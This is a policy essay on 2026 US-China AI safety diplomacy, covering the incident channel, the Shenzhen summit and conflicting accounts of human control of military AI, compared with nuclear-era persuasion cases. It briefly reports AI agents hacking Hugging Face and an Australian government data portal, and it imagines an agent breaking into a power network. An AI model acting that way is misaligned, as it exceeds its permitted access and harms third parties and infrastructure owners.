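At the White House, Xi told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi edition (2026). That appeal can't have produced the incident channel, because American officials had announced plans for it before the two leaders met, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. They add that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

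### A new chip rule on the eve of Shenzhen

Bessent set out what he wanted from the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that their countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable, according to etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service.

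Two days later, the editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to the best American chips. Export controls already kept Chinese companies from buying these chips, but the companies could still rent time on them in data centres outside China. The rule also tightens scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries.

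Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department published it. Bessent, who was in charge of the safety talks, therefore also ran one of the bodies behind the new restrictions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), he had pushed for such action for months and got it hours before leaving for Asia.

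China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* reports that Beijing warned of countermeasures. It adds that the timing was awkward because, under the 2025 trade truce, the United States was to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly, so each government could accuse the other of breaking the truce.

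Anyone in Beijing who already saw American safety proposals as a trap, to use Sullivan's word, now had new evidence for that view. But Xi did not cancel the meeting or drop AI from the agenda. Suspicion may keep China from accepting a limit on its AI but not from holding talks, especially when the talks commit it to so little.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In Xinhua's readout, Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. He wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Trump wanted more cooperation on agriculture, energy and super intelligence. The only agreement in the readout is to draw up an action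 plan for the relationship as a whole.

Bessent gave a second account the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

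Xinhua's readout does not mention military decisions. Nor does any other written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, over a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The claim therefore rests on Bessent's account. He was on the trip, and what he described follows naturally from the Lima statement and fits Xi's remark about human control. A readout is also a summary, so it can omit a point without denying it. But the meeting had few other results, which gave Bessent a reason to present a friendly exchange as an agreement. The presidents probably said something of this kind to each other, but Beijing has not endorsed Bessent's version.

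Even if both governments confirmed the wording, it would leave much undefined. An air-defence system that automatically fires at incoming missiles makes a military decision without a human, but not obviously a "major" one. Both armed forces also want to use more AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that in September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike chosen by a machine is "involved" in the decision but has little real control over it.

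Trump gave the third account, in several versions. On the day of the meeting he told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", Frudd reports. Yet at the summit he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents that statement as the main news.

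These statements may be compatible if "globalist regulation" means rules made by the United Nations, where Beijing would like to make them, and "joint guardrails" means an arrangement between two governments. But "anything to control or stifle" covers far more than United Nations rules. Trump also told Fox News that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and a real limit on the largest AI projects might well do that.

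Xi's position is closer to Trump's than the headlines suggest. He asked for AI to stay under human control, but his reported remarks in Shenzhen and at the White House include no proposal to develop it more slowly. The China Daily editorial recommended that each country play to its own strengths (各展所长) and keep competition within bounds. When American executives and researchers called for a slower pace in September, Guo had responded by urging stronger safeguards and a larger role for the United Nations. Beijing has neither requested nor offered a slowdown in these talks, so in practice it agrees with Trump on that question, although it sounds much more worried.

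### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met again. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that the next round was confirmed for 27 November and that preparations were part of the two countries' trade consultations. On 24 November, a photo caption beside Abiri's column in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Bessent was also due to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the incident channel, and Bessent later mentioned a conversation with the Chinese there. The governments might count that as the November exchange, but neither has published results from it.

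Just before the Shenzhen meeting, several people familiar with the discussions said that the channel was not yet operating, according to To Thema's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ - Σι στη σκιά της Nvidia*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters. They did not say why. Bessent's speech was consistent with their account, since he said only that the two governments had agreed to establish a channel. Until it opens, the governments rely largely on direct contact between senior officials.

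It is also unclear what the channel is for. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments reported by The Straits Times who would answer at each end and whether the text defines an "incident", which could be a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted there, thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

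Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power network, and Chinese engineers trace it to servers in the United States. Washington would have to learn from the company what happened, then tell Beijing that nobody ordered the attack. Beijing would have little reason to believe the message alone, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The message would be more believable if Washington sent it before the Chinese noticed the intrusion, or included the agent's logs and a way to shut the agent down. An incident channel is therefore much more useful if the two sides have agreed beforehand what evidence to send through it.

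### What brought the governments back

The talks could have resumed because someone made a good argument, because a new model was frightening, because AI agents caused trouble in the summer of 2026, or because relations had improved anyway. The dates rule out some combinations of these causes.

Better relations were probably necessary for the AI talks. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and Bessent and He run the AI dialogue alongside the trade talks. Chinese diplomats also seem to have valued the 2024 meeting in Geneva mainly for its effect on the relationship. But better relations did not guarantee prompt talks or results. The thaw after San Francisco led to the Geneva meeting, which produced no results, and the 2025 trade truce did not lead to formal AI talks until September 2026. The thaw explains why the two governments could discuss many subjects, including AI, better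 than it explains why they chose AI.

Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos) seems to have mattered more to Washington than any other model. In his May interview, Bessent named it as the first example of how quickly American models were gaining power, and in the same answer he described talks with China to keep such models from non-state actors. The timing also fits, since Mythos alarmed officials in the spring, before the two governments agreed to talk in May. The evidence that Mythos mattered to Beijing is weaker. In a statement that month, Guo spoke of promoting AI and making it serve human civilisation, which a Chinese spokesperson could have said in any year since 2023.

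Trump's confidence in the American lead may also help explain the change in Washington. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that this confidence "gives him more leeway" to approve the discussions, which fits Trump's habit of mentioning the lead whenever he is asked about guardrails. This explanation is compatible with the effect of Mythos, which frightened his officials but was also the best proof that America was ahead.

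The summer's incidents came too late to explain the May agreement, but they may have changed what the talks were about. In May, Bessent was thinking of criminals and terrorists with powerful models. By September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, the two governments wanted a way to report incidents. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. Still, the reporting channel might have come about without these incidents, because governments that fear misunderstandings often set up hotlines, and in 2025 RAND had suggested starting with incident reporting.

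There is the least evidence for the influence of arguments. Tegmark and Krueger spoke on Capitol Hill in late April, about two weeks before Trump went to Beijing, but neither Trump nor Bessent repeated their warning about loss of control in the May interviews. Someone may have made the case to them in private. A demonstration can also make an old argument more persuasive, so experts who had warned for years about AI and cyberattacks may have had more influence once Mythos existed, which makes the two effects difficult to separate.

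The thaw seems to have made talks possible, and Mythos seems to have given Washington a reason to want them. The incidents probably helped turn a general dialogue into one with a specific task. Beijing's reasons are harder to separate, because it had wanted official talks on AI governance for years, both to improve safety and to gain influence.

### Washington as the government to be persuaded

In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese president was asking for AI to stay under human control, while President Trump needed convincing. Publicly, Trump doubted in May that competitors could agree on guardrails and was reluctant in September to add any, but in November he announced joint ones.

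Xi may deserve some of the credit, but he reportedly spoke of the responsibility of two great powers, which is closer to a moral appeal than to an appeal to American self-interest. It also flatters both countries a little. No public account has him telling Trump that an uncontrolled AI would cause the United States, or Trump himself, to lose power. Krueger complains that Washington has never put the danger plainly to Beijing, and Beijing may never have put it plainly to Washington either.

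Trump also faced pressure at home. Republicans had lost seats in the November midterm elections, and American executives had been warning about their own products for months. The pressure continued after he returned. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a far superior intelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. An American president can hear the case for restraint from his own industry and legislature, so a foreign leader adds little unless he can offer something they can't, such as restraint by China.

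The interests Trump mentions are wealth and victory. Just after he announced the joint guardrails, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent accepts that AI is dangerous but reaches a similar conclusion. He told CNBC that cyberattacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". Convincing him that misuse is dangerous would also have strengthened the case for racing.

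He sees no contradiction between that and human control of military action, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why human control was easy to agree on. Limits on development would directly affect competition, and Beijing has made no concession to Washington that would make them easier to accept, such as offering to hold back one of its own laboratories first.

### What the two sides have and have not agreed

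| Measure | American account | Chinese account | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Not operating in mid-November |
| A regular dialogue on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | One round held; unclear whether a second took place |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent expected it in November | No commitment in Xinhua's readout | No published result |
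| Human control of nuclear weapons use | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 | A statement of principle |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's readout, though Xi wants AI under human control | No written text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump | Not in Xinhua's readout | No definition |
| Limits on developing more powerful AI | Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI | Not among Xi's reported proposals | No agreement |

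The first two measures are the firmest because both governments announced them in similar words. They would count as institutions, the second of the four levels of seriousness, once they had staff and procedures. The exchange on testing is still only something the United States hopes for. Human command of weapons comes closest to reciprocal restraint, because an army that waits for a person to decide gives up some speed. But it limits only how the two countries use AI, and would not stop either from building a system that nobody could control.

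Abiri proposes in his Caixin column that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government has announced this step, which would go further than exchanging methods without limiting development. Common requirements would bind companies in both countries but let them keep building, so Beijing could agree to them without slowing down. Washington would find it harder to agree, because Trump would have to decide whether the requirements were moderate or globalist regulation.

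Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. They may therefore have to settle their dispute over chips and minerals before they can make much more progress on AI safety.

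## Whether rivals have been persuaded this way before

The AI talks between Washington and Beijing are too recent to show whether either government has changed its mind about the risk of losing control of AI. The outcomes of older disputes are known, and archives and memoirs reveal some of what officials said in private. In the five cases below, someone told a rival government that a dangerous weapon, or its spread, threatened that government's own interests. In each case, it matters who made the argument, how the government responded, how long the response took and what else could explain it.

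Five cases can't give a success rate. Historians write more about treaties than about arguments that failed, so famous examples probably make appeals to self-interest look more effective than they are. Including North Korea, the last of the five, partly corrects for that.

### Missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming missiles. The Soviet Union shot down a ballistic missile in a test in 1961 and then began to build an ABM system around Moscow. American officials argued that the system would cost the Soviet Union money without making it safer, because the United States would add enough missiles to get through.

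Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an interceptor costs two units, a warhead costs one, and 100 interceptors stop 100 warheads. If Moscow spends 200 units on interceptors, Washington can cancel their effect by spending 100 on more warheads. Both governments have then spent money, and Moscow is as exposed as before. This was not purely an appeal to self-interest, though, because the American official who described the danger was also announcing that his own side would build the extra warheads.

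Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) says the United States first presented it to Soviet leaders there. According to Read's summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, McNamara urged limits on offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he would agree if the two sides considered the whole arms race together. He also complained that McNamara had taken a "commercial approach" in a recent speech by calling offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later he said that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. President Johnson kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but the summary records no date.

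Kosygin had already heard the argument before that lunch, where a photo caption from the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, describes him as "bemused". In February 1967 he discussed missile defence in London with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. According to an American official's notes from the British record, preserved in the U.S. State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said he "fully understood the view" that defences stimulate new offensive weapons, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very costly. But he rejected a philosophy concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", and he suspected that the British were just supporting the Americans.

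So Kosygin understood the argument four months before Glassboro and still didn't act on it. One reason was that the argument only works if offensive weapons are cheaper than defences, and he found that idea objectionable. He also expected any money saved on defence to go into missiles. The United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, and a ban on defences alone would have left that advantage in place.

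The American ambassador in Moscow tried to deal with this suspicion afterwards. In a letter of 4 August 1967, now at the National Security Archive, he reported telling his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage and that an agreement was in both countries' interests. Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, and had found him much more convincing in private. He added that opponents of an agreement could raise technical objections that a diplomat could not dispute, which the ambassador took as a reference to the Soviet military.

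Timerbaev (2023), a Soviet diplomat who worked on the question, describes in his memoirs how the argument spread within his government. American officials had begun to approach Soviet ones by January 1964, when McNamara and William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, raised the argument with Dobrynin. Other Americans spoke to a deputy foreign minister and to scientists. Kirill Novikov, who ran the foreign ministry's division for international organisations, believed that no system could protect the whole country. He had Timerbaev collect reports of every American approach until there was a "critical mass".

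In late 1965 or early 1966, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed a note asking the Party leadership to order a study of the problem. A leading scientist behind the Soviet ABM programme then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask how anyone could forbid defence. But on 18 March 1966, Moscow told Dobrynin to explore an agreement covering both defensive and offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

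That last detail matters because Washington changed its position too. By Glassboro, Johnson and McNamara were insisting that they wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. The two governments announced in July 1968 that they would negotiate, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until late 1969. In May 1972 they signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The Americans got their limit on defences as part of the package the Soviets had suggested six years earlier.

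By then the American government was giving its own legislators much the same reasons McNamara had given Kosygin. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, telling members of Congress that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems".

At least three other things could explain the treaty. Missile defence was expensive and worked poorly, which Soviet engineers could discover without American help. The Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles, so it had less to fear from a limit. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), a broadcast script from 1968, gives this as the reason the Kremlin was willing to talk, though a journalist's inference is weak evidence of Soviet thinking. And in September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build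 a limited ABM system, so Moscow could now get something concrete in return for giving up its own defences.

Scholars have credited scientists with part of the result. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a community of American strategists developed the theory of arms control, brought it into the Kennedy administration and then helped spread it to the Soviet Union. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which focuses on contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, Matthew Evangelista argues that the centralised Soviet system gave scientists few routes to power, but that those who reached a receptive leader could have a large effect. Notes of one unofficial meeting, kept by the National Security Archive, show the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov accepting an agenda that included "ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin".

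The American argument probably helped, since Timerbaev needed those approaches to put a case before Gromyko. His account may exaggerate the importance of the foreign ministry, where he worked. But it describes a believable way for a foreign argument to succeed, in which officials who already doubted a programme used the argument against colleagues who wanted it. The treaty came more than eight years after the first known approach.

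### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. American officials wanted Moscow to take similar precautions. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them.

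The circumstances were about as favourable to an appeal to self-interest as they could be. A rogue Soviet officer who launched a missile would have killed Americans, but American retaliation would have destroyed the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders also had political reasons to keep warheads away from disloyal officers. Locks did not reduce either country's arsenal or stop its leaders from using it, so neither government had to accept a weaker position.

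The Soviet Union developed strict controls over its warheads, including locks. It is much harder to show that McNaughton's speech contributed to this, because a government so worried about the loyalty of its armed forces might well have done the same on its own. The clearest joint result came in September 1971, when the two governments agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify each other at once of an accident that could lead to nuclear war. The agreement closely resembles the AI incident channel and came almost nine years after the speech.

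Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who also writes about Chinese AI, studied such efforts in his 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*. He argues that a government can pass on a simple safety idea by describing it, but a complex system requires know-how that experts find hard to write down. They can only share it by working together, which requires trust. On this argument, a speech might be enough to tell a rival that locks exist, but not to teach it how to secure a whole nuclear complex.

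China's experience fits reasonably well. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power, safety and security that was "eager to learn" from the United States after relations opened in the 1970s. American and Chinese weapons laboratories later worked together on protecting nuclear material. The Chinese experts were still interested in safety when Washington stopped that work in the late 1990s, amid accusations that China had stolen American weapon designs and fears that the Americans might be teaching more than safety.

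This is an encouraging precedent for reporting AI incidents and perhaps for methods of securing AI laboratories. It offers much less support for Tegmark's hope that governments will forgo superintelligence, because nobody had to give up a weapon to get a lock for it.

### Nuclear winter

The argument most like the warning about superintelligence dates from the 1980s. In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published a study known by their initials, TTAPS. They calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight and severely cool large areas. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes the fierce debate that followed among scientists and policymakers.

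If they were right, a first strike large enough to cause a nuclear winter would ruin the attacker even if it destroyed every enemy missile, whereas ordinary deterrence depends on the enemy shooting back. Sagan suggested that somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause one, depending on their power and targets. Each superpower had many times that number. In the same way, an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its builder whether or not a rival retaliated.

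American intelligence agencies believed that senior Soviet leaders knew of the nuclear winter hypothesis, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (December 1984). Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who promoted the research, had reportedly briefed Foreign Minister Gromyko, the defence minister and a former chief of the general staff. So a Soviet scientist had brought the argument to people who could act on it.

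The agencies nevertheless expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy as a result of the research alone, because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders saw no sign that it had changed American weapons programmes. The second reason matters for AI. If the United States kept building missiles as before, Soviet leaders had little reason to think that the American government believed the scientists who had discovered the danger, even though they were its own.

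Soviet scientists could not easily check the claim either. According to the CIA, their work came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet researcher, had used an American Cray supercomputer during earlier visits, but at home his simplified model took about 40 hours to simulate a year, which a Cray could have done in about eight minutes. The Soviet team predicted a temperature drop of around 40°C over the United States. TTAPS had estimated up to 30°C, and later Western models that allowed for the moderating effect of the oceans gave around 10°C.

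The agencies attributed the higher Soviet figure to unrealistic assumptions about smoke. They reported that Soviet scientists admitted errors in private while publicly treating the disaster as certain. They believed Moscow was mainly interested in propaganda and wanted Western scientists to persuade their own public that the American arsenal was too large and that new weapons were unnecessary. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985) examined whether Soviet scientists had confirmed the hypothesis independently, as they claimed.

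These judgments came from institutions with reasons to be suspicious. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, which paid for Goure's study, and the intelligence agencies all worked for a government whose weapons the hypothesis called into question. The CIA also conceded that nobody knew what Soviet leaders privately thought. But it is hard to dismiss the main finding that Moscow used the warning on its rival without changing its own plans. Sceptics in Washington and Beijing each suspect the other's government of doing the same with AI.

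The assessment also described how Soviet leaders might act if they really feared a nuclear winter. They might stockpile enough food for about a year, move to smaller and more accurate warheads, which start fewer fires, or put more effort into conventional and biological weapons. Most of these measures would make nuclear war less likely to ruin the climate without making the Soviet Union less dangerous. A government that came to fear superintelligence could respond similarly, by building bigger shelters for its officials or by using narrower AI for the same military purpose.

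Mikhail Gorbachev came to power three months after the assessment. In a 2000 Salon interview, *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said they affected his thinking. In 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

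Gorbachev's testimony is the best evidence in any of the five cases that a warning of shared ruin influenced a head of government. But he gave it years later, in an interview mainly about the environment, and he described the warning as a stimulus to conscience rather than to self-interest. In an interview with Der Spiegel (2015), he also mentioned the cost of the arms race and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, a Soviet disaster that no one could dismiss as American propaganda.

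The size of the cuts is another reason for caution. After the 1987 treaty, each superpower still had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads, far above Sagan's range. If Gorbachev had taken the models literally, he would have concluded that the treaty still left his country in danger from its own weapons. The idea of nuclear winter seems more likely to have strengthened a conviction he already held.

Retro Report shows Reagan saying in February 1985 that many reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to end "in no victory for anyone", and he mentioned nuclear winter himself. His administration nevertheless kept modernising its missiles, much as some leaders who now warn about AI continue to build it.

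The propaganda did lasting harm by associating a scientific hypothesis with the government that exploited it, which gave people a new excuse to ignore the evidence. In 2025 the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service claimed that Moscow planned to revive nuclear winter as a campaign aimed at the West. According to Semafor, the purpose was to reduce American support for aid to Ukraine. The Estonians also attributed the theory itself to the KGB, the Soviet security service, although the American assessment of 1984 had traced it to American scientists.

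### China and the spread of nuclear weapons

China's record on arms control is a better guide to how Beijing might respond to an argument about AI. For years China denounced arms control treaties as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. But from 1992 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, as Gill and Medeiros recount in *Foreign and domestic influences on China's arms control and nonproliferation policies*. It also introduced legal controls on sensitive technology exports.

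American diplomats argued that the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles would harm China too, since several of the countries that wanted them were near its borders or its oil supplies. But Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a rising power into global nonproliferation regimes*, attributes a significant part of the change in China's behavior to American "economic and political incentives and disincentives". In 1997, for example, China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Washington then let a long-delayed agreement on civilian nuclear trade with China take effect. China could have accepted such inducements without believing that an Iranian bomb threatened it.

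The published summary of Medeiros's later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, makes the larger claim that American diplomacy helped to shape both China's behaviour and its "gradual recognition of the dangers of proliferation". The two findings are compatible, because an inducement can get a government to set up an export control office, and the people in that office may then come to believe in their work. The book has a chapter on the growth of China's community of arms control experts, which Medeiros calls "a cultural evolution".

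In *Social States*, Johnston studied Chinese diplomacy in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000 and distinguished three reasons to cooperate other than material gain. In mimicking, officials copy what other countries do because they are new to a forum and unsure how to behave. Under social influence, they cooperate to win approval or avoid shame, without changing their minds. In persuasion, they come to believe that cooperation is right or useful.

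Concern for image, pressure and persuasion would leave different evidence. A government that cares about its image will behave best where others are watching and where refusal would isolate it. A government under pressure will go back to its old ways when the pressure stops. Only a persuaded government is likely to keep to a rule in private when it could gain by breaking it.

Johnston attributes China's signing of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 mainly to social influence. The treaty limited China's warhead development, and the United States and Russia had already run far more tests, but staying out would have made China look like the main obstacle to a popular agreement. He found more evidence of persuasion among the Chinese diplomats who attended the ASEAN Regional Forum, a set of regular talks on Asian security. They began to defend cooperative approaches to security that Beijing had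 distrusted. But the forum's commitments were weak, so being persuaded did not require giving up much.

China's export record shows the limits of the change. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* describes a gap between what Beijing declared and what it did, and says Beijing increasingly linked its promises to American arms sales to Taiwan and American missile defence. A country fully convinced that proliferation endangered it would not have used its own restraint as a bargaining chip. Chinese officials could answer that they were only treating non-proliferation the way Washington did, as one item in a larger relationship.

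The United States was not necessarily the main influence either. The Soviet Union had collapsed, China wanted a respectable place in the world after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and nearly every other country was joining the same treaties. Any of these could have led China to join without American arguments. Most plausibly, pressure and concern for status changed Chinese conduct first, and belief followed among specialists, over ten years or more.

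Someone who waits for Chinese leaders to sincerely fear superintelligence before proposing anything may be waiting for something that usually comes after cooperation. But the method depends on most countries having already accepted a rule, so that China stands out by refusing it. No such rule exists for superintelligence, and the United States would stand out at least as much by refusing one.

### North Korea

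For more than twenty years, American officials have told Beijing that North Korea's nuclear weapons are bad for China. The argument is strong because a nuclear North Korea gives Japan and South Korea a reason to build their own bombs, brings more American forces and missile defences to the region, and could start a war on China's border. China can recognize these risks without trusting Washington.

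Chinese leaders accepted much of it. China hosted talks among six governments from 2003 and voted for United Nations sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. In 2016 and 2017 it voted for much harsher sanctions, including a ban on North Korean coal exports. By then the Trump administration had also told Xi that he would get a better trade deal if he helped solve the problem, and it was threatening North Korea with war, so China's votes don't show that the argument alone worked.

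The change did not last. Enforcement weakened after Trump began meeting North Korea's leader in 2018, and in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a new round of sanctions. North Korea has kept its weapons throughout.

China already considered North Korea's nuclear weapons undesirable, but it feared the country's collapse more, because that could send refugees across the border and put American troops next to China. Pressure strong enough to make the regime disarm might also have brought it down. Repeated American warnings about the danger of the weapons did not address this greater fear.

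One episode suggests that a warning may not persuade a rival even when it comes true. In July 2016 Washington and Seoul agreed to deploy an American missile defence system called THAAD in South Korea, citing the North Korean threat. American officials had predicted exactly this kind of harm to China. China responded by punishing South Korean businesses and blamed the United States for the deployment. If an American AI system caused serious damage in China, Beijing could likewise blame the Americans rather than conclude that AI is dangerous.

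In the North Korean case, Washington was asking China to control a third country, whereas with AI, Beijing would only have to control its own companies. A defender of self-interest appeals could therefore call North Korea a poor test. But China's ranking of its fears has a close counterpart in AI, because a leader can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still be more afraid of falling behind.

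### How the cases compare

| Case | Argument to the listener | What the listener did | Time | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Your defences will make us add missiles | Signed the ABM Treaty | Over 8 years | Cost, parity and the planned American system |
| Weapon locks | A rogue launch would ruin you too | Developed controls; agreed to report accidents | Almost 9 years | Moscow's own fear of disloyal officers |
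| Nuclear winter | Even a successful attack would ruin the attacker | Used it as propaganda, then cut some missiles under Gorbachev | About 4 years | Cost, Chernobyl and a new leader |
| Non-proliferation | The spread of weapons endangers China | Joined treaties and controlled exports, with gaps | 10 years or more | Pressure, rewards and status |
| North Korea | Its bomb makes China less safe | Supported sanctions, then blocked new ones | Over 20 years without lasting success | A greater fear of collapse |

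The argument alone cannot explain what the listener did in any of these cases. It seems to have contributed most to the ABM Treaty, where the listener already doubted the weapon and could get a matching limit in return. It contributed least on North Korea, even though the listener agreed with most of it. A government's agreement about the danger was therefore a poor guide to whether it would act, and how much it stood to lose by acting was a better guide.

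In the nuclear cases, appeals also worked through people inside the government they were meant to persuade. Novikov collected American arguments because he wanted to use them, and Velikhov could brief ministers whom Sagan could not reach. That supports the view that governments learn from their own experts. But Velikhov also ran the research that Moscow used for propaganda, so a trusted local expert who brings a warning to leaders can also serve their campaign against a rival.

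### Where AI is harder

The danger from superintelligence is less well demonstrated than most of these dangers were. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, whereas by 1967 both superpowers had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons and their engineers could calculate whether interceptors would stop them. Nuclear winter is the closer comparison, because people knew of it only from models. The CIA thought that confidence in the hypothesis would probably have to wait for measurements of large fires. It also predicted that Soviet officials would demand exceptionally high standards of proof, because the hypothesis contradicted their plans for fighting a war. Governments whose economic plans depend on AI have a similar reason to keep asking for more evidence.

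AI researchers can test existing models, as Chinese teams already do, whereas the climate modellers could not burn a city to test their predictions. But the results would persuade a sceptic only if he accepted that misbehaviour in today's systems is evidence about much more capable ones.

Governments would also give up more by not racing to build AI than the superpowers gave up in these earlier cases. Missile defence was so expensive and unreliable that both superpowers could abandon most of it with some relief, and a lock on a warhead cost little. AI could bring wealth and military power even to a government that never builds a superintelligence. A story in Timerbaev's memoirs suggests that a large reward can weaken a government's commitment to its principles. In the late 1970s, about a decade after the Soviet Union had helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Libya offered it $10 billion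 for facilities that could support a nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet negotiators agreed in principle. When Timerbaev expressed doubts, an official asked whether the foreign ministry understood how much money was involved. The ministry resisted the project and later won a commission to review nuclear exports, but Timerbaev thinks the deal failed mainly because Libya ran out of money.

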